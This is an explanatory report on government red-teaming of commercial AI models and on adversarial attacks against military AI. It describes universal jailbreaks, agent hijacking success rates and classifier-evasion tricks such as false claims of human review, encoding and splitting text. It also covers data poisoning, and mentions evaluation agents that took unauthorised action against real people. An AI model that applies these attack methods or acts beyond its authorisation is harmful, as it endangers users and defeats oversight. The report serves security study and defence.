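When the testers find a flaw, they report it privately. The developer reproduces the attack and changes the system, and the testers attack it again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes meetings with UK AISI about once a week from May to August 2025. In response to some of AISI's reports, OpenAI changed the product's software, changed how it enforced its rules, or trained the classifiers further.

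Findings about American models usually appear in the developer's blog post or system card, which describes the kind of flaw but not how to exploit it. Withholding the method is sensible while the same attack might work on other companies' models. But these accounts also tend to omit how many attempts the testers made and which flaws remained, and publishing those details would not help an attacker much.

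### What each level of access reveals

OpenAI's post and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) list what the companies gave the testers. Each item helps answer a different question.

| What the developer provides | What testers can find out |
|---|---|
| The finished product | Whether an attack works from start to finish, and whether the parts fit together badly |
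| A version with safeguards removed | How much dangerous help the model could give |
| Versions with only some safeguards | Which layers an attack gets past |
| Design documents and the exact content rules | Where weaknesses are likely, and which forbidden requests the filters miss |
| Classifier scores, or the monitor's written reasoning | Whether a failed attempt came close |
| Prototypes before launch | Flaws that the developer can still remove by changing the design |
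| An exemption from account bans | What a long series of attempts would turn up |

Seeing the classifier's scores saves testers a lot of time. Suppose a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.5, and a tester tries four wordings that score 0.98, 0.97, 0.81 and 0.99. An outsider would see four refusals and learn almost nothing, but the tester sees that the third wording lowered the score and works from there, much as an evasion attack follows the gradient.

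Testers can measure what a jailbreak achieves by trying it on a version of the model without safeguards. Some jailbreaks get past the filters but confuse the model so much that its answers are useless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

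Testers with more access are less like real attackers. In 2025, AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring model and didn't have to worry about being banned. They could therefore find flaws that a criminal would probably have missed, but the time they took is a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen the same information would be closer to the testers' position.

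Testing powerful models can also do harm. In 2026, during a routine evaluation of hacking ability, AI agents that UK AISI was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later described changes to the security of its testing environment. Although the evaluation did not test safeguards, a developer might reasonably ask about the incident before giving an outside body a model without safeguards.

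### Hijacking an agent

The best-documented early test dates from January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It covered agent hijacking, or prompt injection against an AI agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test's design.

The institute used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing instructions for a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks.

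The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time. American and British testers then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model and kept the rest for the final measurement. The best new attack worked on 81% of the held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the agent's exact job.

As with the defences against altered images, attacks designed for the target did far better than published ones.

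The institute also broke down the results for five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Success rates averaged 57% but varied widely by task. File theft rarely succeeded, though it would do far more damage than the harmless email. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded, and could enable an ordinary cyberattack. Because the average counts these tasks equally, it is a poor measure of the danger to a user.

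When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always succeed at least once. The rate was only 80% because the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time. The previous section's calculation that 3,000 messages were almost sure to hijack a model also assumed independence, so it probably overstates how well simple repetition works, and an attacker does better by changing the attack.

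### Flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. The testers found two flaws in its ordinary software. At first, CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker.

The testers then combined the two flaws with an agent hijacking attack. In some circumstances, this would have let an attacker remotely control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

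A conventional security team might have dismissed the software flaws, and a team that only tested prompts would probably not have found them. The case supports the agencies' advice to treat AI security as part of cybersecurity. The repair could be so quick because blocking any one step stops the whole attack, and programmers can patch ordinary software in a day even though nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection.

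AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports, which included universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system. Testing the finished product was especially useful because AISI found settings that let harmful content in or out unchecked, which testing the model or the classifier alone would not have revealed.

Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models. Anthropic reported that falsely claiming a person had already reviewed harmful material could get it past an early version, and that other attacks disguised harmful text with codes or split it into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built software that automatically improved attacks and turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

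After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack, because it concluded that the design was vulnerable to a whole class of similar attacks. Findings that expose a design flaw are probably the most valuable kind, and testers are more likely to make them when they work with a system for months than when they get a week before launch.

The companies published these accounts themselves, on the same day in September 2025. AISI confirmed the collaboration but added no figures. The accounts are good evidence that government testers found serious flaws in widely used products, because a company is unlikely to invent flaws in its own product. They are weaker evidence that the repairs lasted, since the companies had reason to present the flaws as fixed.

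### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test a model without the developer's permission if anyone can download the model's weights. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers 19 benchmarks, most of them unrelated to security.

In security tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

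Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The results support choosing an American model over one of these three for an agent that reads strangers' emails, but they don't show that the American models are secure. The 8% is the rate for a common technique, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 11% to 81% when testers designed attacks for it.

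The results also do not apply to every Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a newer model from another Chinese developer. It is dated July 8, after the Trump administration had reportedly halted CAISI's public model assessments in June. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. Testers then used software that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones.

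GLM-5.2's protection against misuse was uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but had no openly malicious wording. It refused none of them, a weakness that a test using only openly malicious requests would have missed.

For the security and misuse tests, CAISI left the American companies' classifiers on and added none to GLM-5.2. This setup matches what people get when they subscribe to an American service or run the Chinese model themselves, so the results are useful to buyers. They don't show which company trained its model better, because the American models had the extra protection of classifiers. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals by altering the weights, however well it resists jailbreaks.

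### GPT-5.5 and its successors

The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, which OpenAI updated in April 2026, describes the model as having the company's "strongest set of safeguards to date." AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A working jailbreak might therefore have given an attacker a lot of help.

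OpenAI changed the safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the company said its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly run the tests needed to verify this. OpenAI released the model anyway, and no rule required it to wait.

Transformer's Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked, though he accepted that it might have. His complaint is fair, and OpenAI's claim also covered only jailbreaks that testers had already verified. Even a retest confirming that those were blocked would have shown little about new ones.

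AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before the model's release in July 2026, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards between rounds. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, with no apparent loss of ability.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI had unusually detailed access, so an outsider would probably have needed longer to find them. Still, the repeated failures suggest that OpenAI was blocking individual attacks faster than it was removing their common cause.

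OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of tasks in early testing with blocking on, and on none after the company strengthened its safeguards. The 0% result applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI's results show that there can be many others.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, is much harder to jailbreak. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI chose the tests and knew them in advance. UK AISI's published work on Astra that month examined the model's tendency to carry out supply-chain attacks in simulations without authorisation, rather than its resistance to jailbreaks.

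### What a broken or unbroken safeguard means

A successful jailbreak does not by itself show that a model is unsafe, because every model can be jailbroken. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. CAISI and AISI helped analyse a public contest in which people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

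It is more useful to know how much work the attack took, what access the testers had, how many kinds of request it worked on, and how good the answers were. An attack that takes an expert months and produces one mediocre answer is a minor problem. GPT-5.6's results are more worrying by most of these measures, though the testers' privileged access makes the hours they spent hard to interpret.

A failure to break a model is even harder to interpret. If testers make 300 independent attempts and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, since 300 attempts at that rate would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). And if the rate is 1%, the next person to make 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures instead of choosing attempts at random, and they can wait for someone to publish a better method.

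The developers reply that an attacker has to get past more than the model and its filters. In the 2025 tests, AISI's attempts to develop universal attacks eventually set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that a malicious user who did the same would probably attract attention and lose the account before finishing. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers after the fact to look for jailbreak attempts that its faster ones missed.

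Banning accounts does add protection. If each attempt has a 5% chance of triggering a ban and an attacker needs 100 attempts to perfect a jailbreak, the chance of finishing on one account is only about 0.6%. But an attacker who can open new accounts would expect to lose about five of them, which might deter a casual attacker but not an intelligence service. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account and whether the company can connect it to the old one.

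Bans are also less effective against users who get a finished jailbreak from someone else or develop one on a downloaded model, because the company sees few of their failed attempts. And monitoring misses some high-risk cases. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases.

Cyber requests are harder to police because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool for this reason, and it runs a separate program that gives vetted security researchers more freedom. Its argument about bans is therefore more convincing for biology, the subject of the 2025 tests, than for the cyber jailbreaks that AISI kept finding in 2026.

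### The two institutes compared

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the institutes in mid-2026. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The Associated Press's figure of $10 million, given in the first section, appears to leave out the loan.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
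|---|---|---|
| Funding | About $15 million | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Fewer than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Power to order a test or repair | None | None |
| Flaws credited in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | None | Several |

The last row doesn't prove that CAISI's testers are worse than AISI's. They found the ChatGPT Agent flaws in 2025, and Transformer reports that many people consider them among the best technical experts in Washington. CAISI also spends part of its small budget on Chinese models, and a company might leave out CAISI's private findings. But AISI can afford to test the same safeguards for months, and both developers say testers find the more complex flaws that way.

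AISI also appears to have more influence in its own government. It works with the NCSC, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. These links could help it learn which attacks hostile states are trying, though how much intelligence it receives isn't public.

The U.S. government has restricted commercial models, but its testers don't have the power to do so. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and White House advisers argued over. The NSA, not CAISI, is also responsible for applying the secret benchmark under Executive Order 14409.

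A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the institute harder to abolish and give it a few more testers. A developer could still release a model before the institute had checked repairs to the model's safeguards.

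## Attacking an enemy's military AI

An army that wants to fool an enemy's drone may not know which model the drone runs, can't practise on that model, and won't be told by the enemy whether an attack worked. CAISI and UK AISI, by contrast, can ask a developer for a classifier's scores and see at once whether a jailbreak has worked.

DefenseScoop reported that Matt Turek of DARPA described a sticker that could make a model overlook an object or mistake a tank for a school bus. He said that attackers can "sometimes" make such a sticker if they know the algorithm. In a war, it is hard both to learn the enemy's algorithm and to make the sticker.

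### From reconnaissance to result

Suppose an army wants to hide a missile launcher from enemy drones whose software looks for vehicles in video. It has to:

1. Learn what the enemy uses: the sensors, the design of the model and the data behind it. Captured drones, spies and published papers can all help.
2. Build a substitute by training its own model on similar pictures.
3. Design a pattern that hides the launcher from the substitute and, with luck, from the real model.
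4. Deliver the pattern, which means painting or printing it and having the drone's camera record it clearly enough. An attacker could instead corrupt the enemy's training data or break into the enemy's network.
5. Judge whether it worked.

Suppose the army has a 0.5 chance of learning enough about the enemy's AI. If it does, it has a 0.4 chance of building a good substitute model, then a 0.5 chance of designing a pattern that transfers from the substitute to the enemy's system, and then a 0.5 chance of delivering it. The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

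These figures are invented, but they show why laboratory results look so much better than field results. A researcher usually has the target model already and feeds the altered picture straight into it, so only the design can fail. With these figures, the attack would succeed 50% of the time in the laboratory and 5% in the field.

A perfect design method would raise the army's chance of success from 5% to 10%. Stealing the enemy's weights would help more, because it would make the first two steps certain and raise the chance to 25%. Painting twenty launchers instead of one would help less than it seems, because all the patterns come from the same substitute and will probably all fail if it is wrong.

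The last step determines whether anyone can rely on the disguise, though not whether it works. Suppose enemy drones leave an undisguised launcher alone on 60% of passes, because of cloud or more urgent targets, and always leave a launcher alone if its disguise works. After one pass without an attack, the chance that the disguise works rises only from 5% to 8%. After five, it is about 40%, if the passes are independent. A commander who moved the launcher into the open on that evidence would be taking a large risk.

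### RAND's Jeep

The most detailed public study of these steps is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. It describes a hypothetical search by the US military for one valuable enemy asset, using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI sifts the data, and people check only what it flags. The enemy tries to stop the AI from flagging the asset.

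The study assumed that the enemy would have to change physical objects or signals. An enemy who could alter the pictures inside an American network could also do worse things there.

For the first two steps, the team trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The classifier labeled 73% of normal pictures correctly. The team then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying how much the attacker knew.

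| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who lacked knowledge of the target model did only ten points worse, but this result may understate the value of espionage. The attacker could change every pixel, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the substitute model may have closely resembled the target because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. Blurring the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera made the attack only slightly worse, but an army with few pictures from the enemy's thermal cameras would face a larger mismatch than blurring creates.

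The team also tried two defences. The first was to keep spare models to replace any whose weights an enemy had stolen. Dividing the training data among three models weakened each one, and their accuracy under the least informed attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. The second defence was to shuffle the pixels before feeding them to the model, which made attacks much less effective but cut the model's normal accuracy by 20%.

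To deliver the attack, researchers printed adversarial patches designed to fool three vehicle detectors, fixed some to a Jeep and laid others along its route. They then drove the Jeep around a remote site with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. The attacker had full knowledge of the detectors.

When the team added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches had much less effect. At 100 feet they made the detectors less accurate at locating the Jeep, and in one example a single Jeep was marked as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared.

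The problem is scale, because a one-metre-wide patch that stops working above 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide to look the same to the same camera from 25,000 feet. A longer lens would reduce that figure, but the attacker doesn't know which lens the enemy has. Zhang and colleagues think an attacker might need patches at least the size of football fields, which would be too large to put on moving vehicles.

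Video makes hiding even harder. At 30 frames a second, a patch that works on 99% of frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds if the failures were independent, and software could join those detections into a track. In practice the failures would probably cluster, for instance when the vehicle turns, so the drone might miss the vehicle for a minute and then get a clear view.

The detectors were poorly suited to the test. None had a category for Jeeps, two were not meant for deserts, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. A proper military detector might have been harder to fool, or it might have given the patches a clearer target.

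Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects threaten Pentagon systems less than academic research implies. They couldn't reproduce some published attacks at all and suspected that the original papers had shown only their best examples. The Jeep test supports their conclusion for aircraft that watch from far away. The support is weaker for small attack drones, which must come within 100 feet of a target to hit it, because the patches had some effect at that range.

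### Radar, voices and several sensors at once

Paint doesn't affect imaging radar, so attacking it takes a different method. RAND simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes about a foot wide that appear as bright spots in radar images. Placing them on vehicles cut a detector's combined score for finding vehicles and naming their type from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images containing reflectors brought the score back to 56%. A human analyst can also tell from a bright spot that somebody has put something there.

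In the test on intercepted speech, simple methods worked better than the sophisticated one. A speaker-recognition system identified 82% of Mandarin clips correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70% under an adversarial attack that adds inaudible noise, to 56% with ordinary static, and to 32% with a lower sampling rate. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate seriously reduced accuracy, and listeners didn't notice the change in the audio.

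This comparison is a little unfair to the adversarial attack, which its inventors designed to defeat transcription. It could make software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", but background noise destroyed the effect when the team played the altered clip into a microphone and sent it by radio. A newer method called FAKEBOB had worked over the air in 70% to 100% of tests, mostly with a loudspeaker beside a microphone in a quiet room.

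The obvious defence is to combine sensors, since a printed patch does not affect radar. However, combining them badly can be dangerous even without an attacker. RAND points to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time. An enemy might try to cause this kind of repeated reclassification rather than make something invisible.

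### Results since 2022

Later assessments mostly agree with RAND about the gap between laboratory and field, which also led DARPA to start SABER. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) warns that attacks from academic papers may fail in real situations. It considers ordinary hacking of a system's AI components often more practical, if the attacker can gain access.

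The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, likewise says that strong cyber defence is the first protection against probably most adversarial attacks. In the five-step chain, a break-in can give the attacker both the model's weights and a way to deliver the attack.

These are expert judgements rather than results from new trials. RAND's detectors were already ordinary in 2022, so the 100-foot limit can't be used to predict what a drone built in 2026 can resist.

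Poisoning avoids the problems of glare and distance because the attacker acts before the enemy deploys the model. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) treats it as a national security risk, and the Israeli institute INSS, which published it, stresses in its summary that users may experience the effects without ever seeing the manipulated data. But the enemy might discard the data, train a different model on it or never use the trained model in war, and the poisoner might not find out.

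### Tricks that fool the machine but not a guard

An attacker can sometimes fool a military AI system without using any mathematics. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a test described in a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI. DARPA's Squad X programme had built a system to detect people approaching a squad, and engineers trained it for six days on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor and touch it undetected.

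All eight evaded detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and none of the eight looked like a person walking. This is an example of *distributional shift*, in which a model receives data unlike the data it was trained on.

The Marines only had to guess well what the training data had left out, without a substitute model or a gradient. The test usefully corrects RAND's conclusion by showing that a box can work even though a computed pattern may be impractical. But the evidence is an anecdote that a DARPA official told Scharre about eight people and one experimental system. Scharre said that the test didn't reflect what AI could do by 2023. More varied training data would probably have defeated the box.

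A human guard would have stopped the people giggling inside the box, but might not have noticed the one disguised as a fir tree from a distance. Armies have long used smokescreens, thermal camouflage and jamming, which work on people or on any sensor. Counter-AI in the narrower sense exploits mistakes that a person wouldn't make, so people who check the machine's work may catch them.

In RAND's scenario, people review only what the AI flags, so someone hiding has to fool only the AI. Decoys have to fool the reviewers too, or else overwhelm them with false detections. If analysts can check 200 detections a day, and decoys add 1,990 false detections to 10 real ones, each real target has only a 10% chance of being checked that day. RAND left decoys out of its study, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't cover them.

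### Ukraine

Deception and counter-deception are rapid in the war in Ukraine, but much of this activity targets people and radio links. After a visit in 2024, Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that both sides used drones heavily and that people piloted most of them remotely. A decoy that fools a pilot watching a video feed is old-fashioned deception, and an enemy could disable the drone by jamming the pilot's link without knowing anything about machine learning.

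A closer case comes from *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law. Ukraine built an acoustic system to locate low-flying Russian drones, Russia muffled the drones, and Ukraine adjusted its detection algorithms. This shows an army adapting to an opponent's algorithm. But a quieter drone is also harder for a person to hear, so the case isn't evidence that Russia attacked a weakness specific to machine learning.

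Kwik uses the case to predict that attacks on military AI will become more common as armies use more of it. That seems likely, because more autonomous drones would give an enemy more models to deceive.

Any one attack may not stay useful for long at the pace of change seen in Ukraine. Defense One (2025) describes engineers rewriting drone software within hours to counter jamming, and electronic warfare units changing their techniques weekly. Zhang and colleagues draw the same lesson from the radar contest of the Second World War, in which the side that noticed and fixed failures faster gained the advantage. They estimate that an owner can update software within hours of preparing a fix, though training people takes weeks.

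Noticing the attack may be the slowest part of the enemy's response. Operators can see a false alarm, but they receive no alert when a drone fails to detect a launcher. An attack that hides objects might therefore keep working much longer than one that creates decoys.

### What governments say and what they can do

The United States has the most public material on counter-AI, and its official documents present counter-AI mainly as something to defend against. For example, the NSA's legal duty on counter-AI is to write guidance on defending against it. NSPM-11 orders the collection of intelligence on threatening foreign AI. This intelligence would help with the chain's first step, but it also serves defence and diplomacy, so the order doesn't prove that anyone is preparing attacks.

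Budgets are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Defense One found more than $500 million in the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 research request for adaptable electronic warfare and drone systems, a category that could include both jammers and tools for deceiving image recognisers.

The word "offensive" can mislead. In The Cipher Brief, a former head of digital transformation at the CIA calls for offensive counter-AI capabilities but gives the example of red teams that attack America's own systems.

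In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of opposing countries' military AI, even in peacetime. He proposes doing this under the law on covert action, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. He thinks an engineer working inside the opponent's programme would be the surest but riskiest way to insert the poisoned data.

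Conti, a graduate student at the Army's legal school, was giving a personal view. His article is evidence that an officer could propose the idea in public, but not that the government had adopted it. If it had, it would have kept the operation secret.

There is less evidence about other powers. Conti writes that China and Russia are developing defences such as data checks, adversarial training and monitoring for odd behaviour, but he names no system that has them. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, lists military texts that treat attacks on AI as a major concern, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, NATO's 2021 AI strategy, and an American institute's study of Chinese military thinking. He cites all of them to show concern about being attacked, not plans to attack others.

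| | Public evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A legal definition, orders to collect intelligence on foreign AI, and DARPA's red team | Documented interest and relevant skills, but no documented operation |
| US Army lawyer | Conti's proposal to poison foreign training data | An individual's aspiration |
| China | Conti's account of its defences, and an American study of its military writing | Claimed defences and concern |
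| Russia | Quieter drones in Ukraine, and Conti's account of its defences | A reported countermeasure that doesn't depend on AI, and claimed defences |
| NATO | Its 2021 strategy | Concern about attacks |

The case that a country could attack an enemy's military AI is strongest for the United States, because much of what SABER's contractors learn about printing patches or combining them with hacking should also apply to foreign machines. It is not known whether anyone has tried this.

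### Does offence help defence?

Trying out attacks is a good way to learn which threats are real. RAND recommends that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks, in simulation or with physical objects, instead of assuming that they all work. Without RAND's own tests, the military might have spent heavily on defending high-flying cameras against adversarial stickers.

Most of that benefit, however, comes from attacking one's own systems. An army can test an attack by driving its own Jeep under its own drone. It would learn more about foreign models and about delivering attacks under fire from real operations, but it would often struggle to tell why an operation had failed. The defensive argument therefore supports red teams much better than it supports Conti's proposal.

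His military argument for the proposal is that poisoning takes little effort compared with finding and removing the poison. It could also work without causing many errors, because an army that distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human decisions. Kwik similarly argues that an attack can succeed by persuading the enemy to withdraw the system.

One argument against attacking an enemy's military AI is that the enemy can imitate the attack. It can photograph a physical patch, add the images to its training data and copy the patch. Kwik notes that a poor insurgent group needs no AI weapons of its own to mount such attacks, only a 3D printer and capable engineers. Conti accepts that the United States is especially exposed because its military and defence-related AI uses open, commercial and foreign data. A country that relies heavily on AI has more to lose if such attacks become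 normal, although opponents may develop them whatever it does.

An army that plans to exploit a flaw in an enemy's AI also has a reason not to warn others whose systems have the same flaw, which can leave those systems open to attack.

A more serious objection is that a poisoned system's errors could kill civilians. Conti's plan assumes that a less accurate enemy system is a weaker one, but he acknowledges that an enemy might keep using it anyway. If a targeting model confuses types of vehicle, the enemy may spare an American truck and hit a bus. Conti proposes limiting the poison to triggers that would occur only in clearly military situations, and preparing for the enemy to blame the United States if civilians die. Limiting the triggers is difficult because the poisoner can't test them on the finished model, and TrojAI's researchers found that even clean models respond to triggers nobody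 planted.

### When a deceived weapon kills civilians

Kwik's Lieber Institute article describes a fictional occupied town where automatic sentry guns shoot dozens of people coming home from market, all carrying toy turtles that a vendor had handed out. The occupier's opponent had covered the turtles with a pattern that made the guns' software mistake them for rifles. MIT researchers have actually made a turtle that Google's image classifier labeled a rifle from almost any angle.

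The laws of war generally allow deception, including ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false signals. They prohibit using civilians as shields, and they prohibit perfidy, which means winning an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection and then betraying that trust. No treaty deals specifically with deceiving AI, so lawyers have to work from these older rules.

The main question is who made the attack, because an attacker must choose military targets, take precautions, and call off a strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A party that only interferes with someone else's weapon must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it doesn't have to weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage. If both sides can say that the other was the attacker, civilians may lose the protection of the rules on attacks.

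The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding 2020 statement by legal experts, covers a hacker who gains partial control of a weapon. If the hacker picks the target, or intends the weapon to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately, the hacker becomes responsible for the violence. If the hacker only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the manual suggests that an attacker's duties stay with the weapon's owner.

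William Boothby, a specialist in the law of weapons, similarly separates taking over a weapon from a "parry", which only turns the weapon away from its target. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* also doubts that deflecting a weapon without aiming it at something else counts as an attack.

Kwik goes further than the manual. He considers the deceiver an attacker whenever violent harm is reasonably foreseeable, even if the deceiver doesn't want it.

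| What the deceiver wants | Example | Is the deception an attack, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires on its own side | A tank misidentifies friendly tanks | Yes |
| The weapon fires on civilians | The turtles | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| The weapon fires at anything | A system wastes shots on imaginary tanks | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| The weapon becomes less accurate | General poisoning of its training data | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
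| The weapon overlooks the deceiver's forces | A pattern on uniforms | Usually not |

His reason is that even a careful owner may be unable to detect a pattern that people can't see, so leaving all the duties with the owner could mean that nobody carries them out. The owner still has to monitor the weapon and withdraw it if it becomes unreliable, whatever the deceiver has done. His rule seems better than the manual's for hidden patterns, because the person who made the pattern knows most about what it will do.

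The rule is harder to apply to poisoning. Someone who corrupts a dataset can't easily foresee where an army will use the resulting model, so Kwik thinks general poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. A trojan is more likely to count, since its maker has much more control over when and where it acts. Conti's precaution of adding a narrow trigger would therefore make the United States more clearly the attacker, with an attacker's duties to civilians, but it would also make those duties easier to fulfil.

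Hiding soldiers from an enemy's AI also raises the question of perfidy. Suppose a pattern on their sunglasses makes an autonomous tank label them as Red Cross staff. Kwik leans towards thinking this isn't perfidy, because the rule concerns deceiving a person, and a machine only runs its program. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the false label. The soldiers also may not know which label the tank gave them, only that it didn't shoot.

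Kwik's reading fits the wording of the rule better than its purpose. An army that learned of the trick might program its weapons to ignore Red Cross labels, which would put real medical staff in more danger. His view on imaginary civilians is easier to accept, because nobody is used as a shield when a pattern makes a surveillance system detect dozens of people on the roof of an empty arms depot.

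Kwik admits that his test may give no clear answer for swarms, groups of drones that coordinate without a central controller. An enemy could insert a fake drone that sends misleading messages to the others, and perhaps neither side could predict what the swarm would do next.

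## Data seeding and model copying by foreign actors

Major Conti only proposed poisoning foreign training data, but some researchers think Russian propagandists are already trying to influence Western chatbots through the web pages those chatbots use. American agencies also accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their answers. Neither method requires a break-in, because anyone can publish a web page or ask a chatbot a question. This makes it hard to distinguish an attacker from an ordinary publisher or customer, and harder still to show that a government is behind the attack.

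### Two ways into a chatbot's answers

A false story on the web can reach a chatbot through training or through live search.

Training on web pages takes months, but the effect can last as long as the model is in use. In live search, the chatbot turns the user's question into a search query, fetches a few pages and summarises them. A false page can appear in answers within hours of publication without changing the model's weights, and the developer can stop this by blocking the site.

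A chatbot's link to a page containing a false story suggests that it found the page through live search. If it repeats the story with search switched off, it may have learned the story in training or made it up.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, coined the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false stories to influence large language models. The term covers both routes, so people sometimes mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

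### The Pravda network

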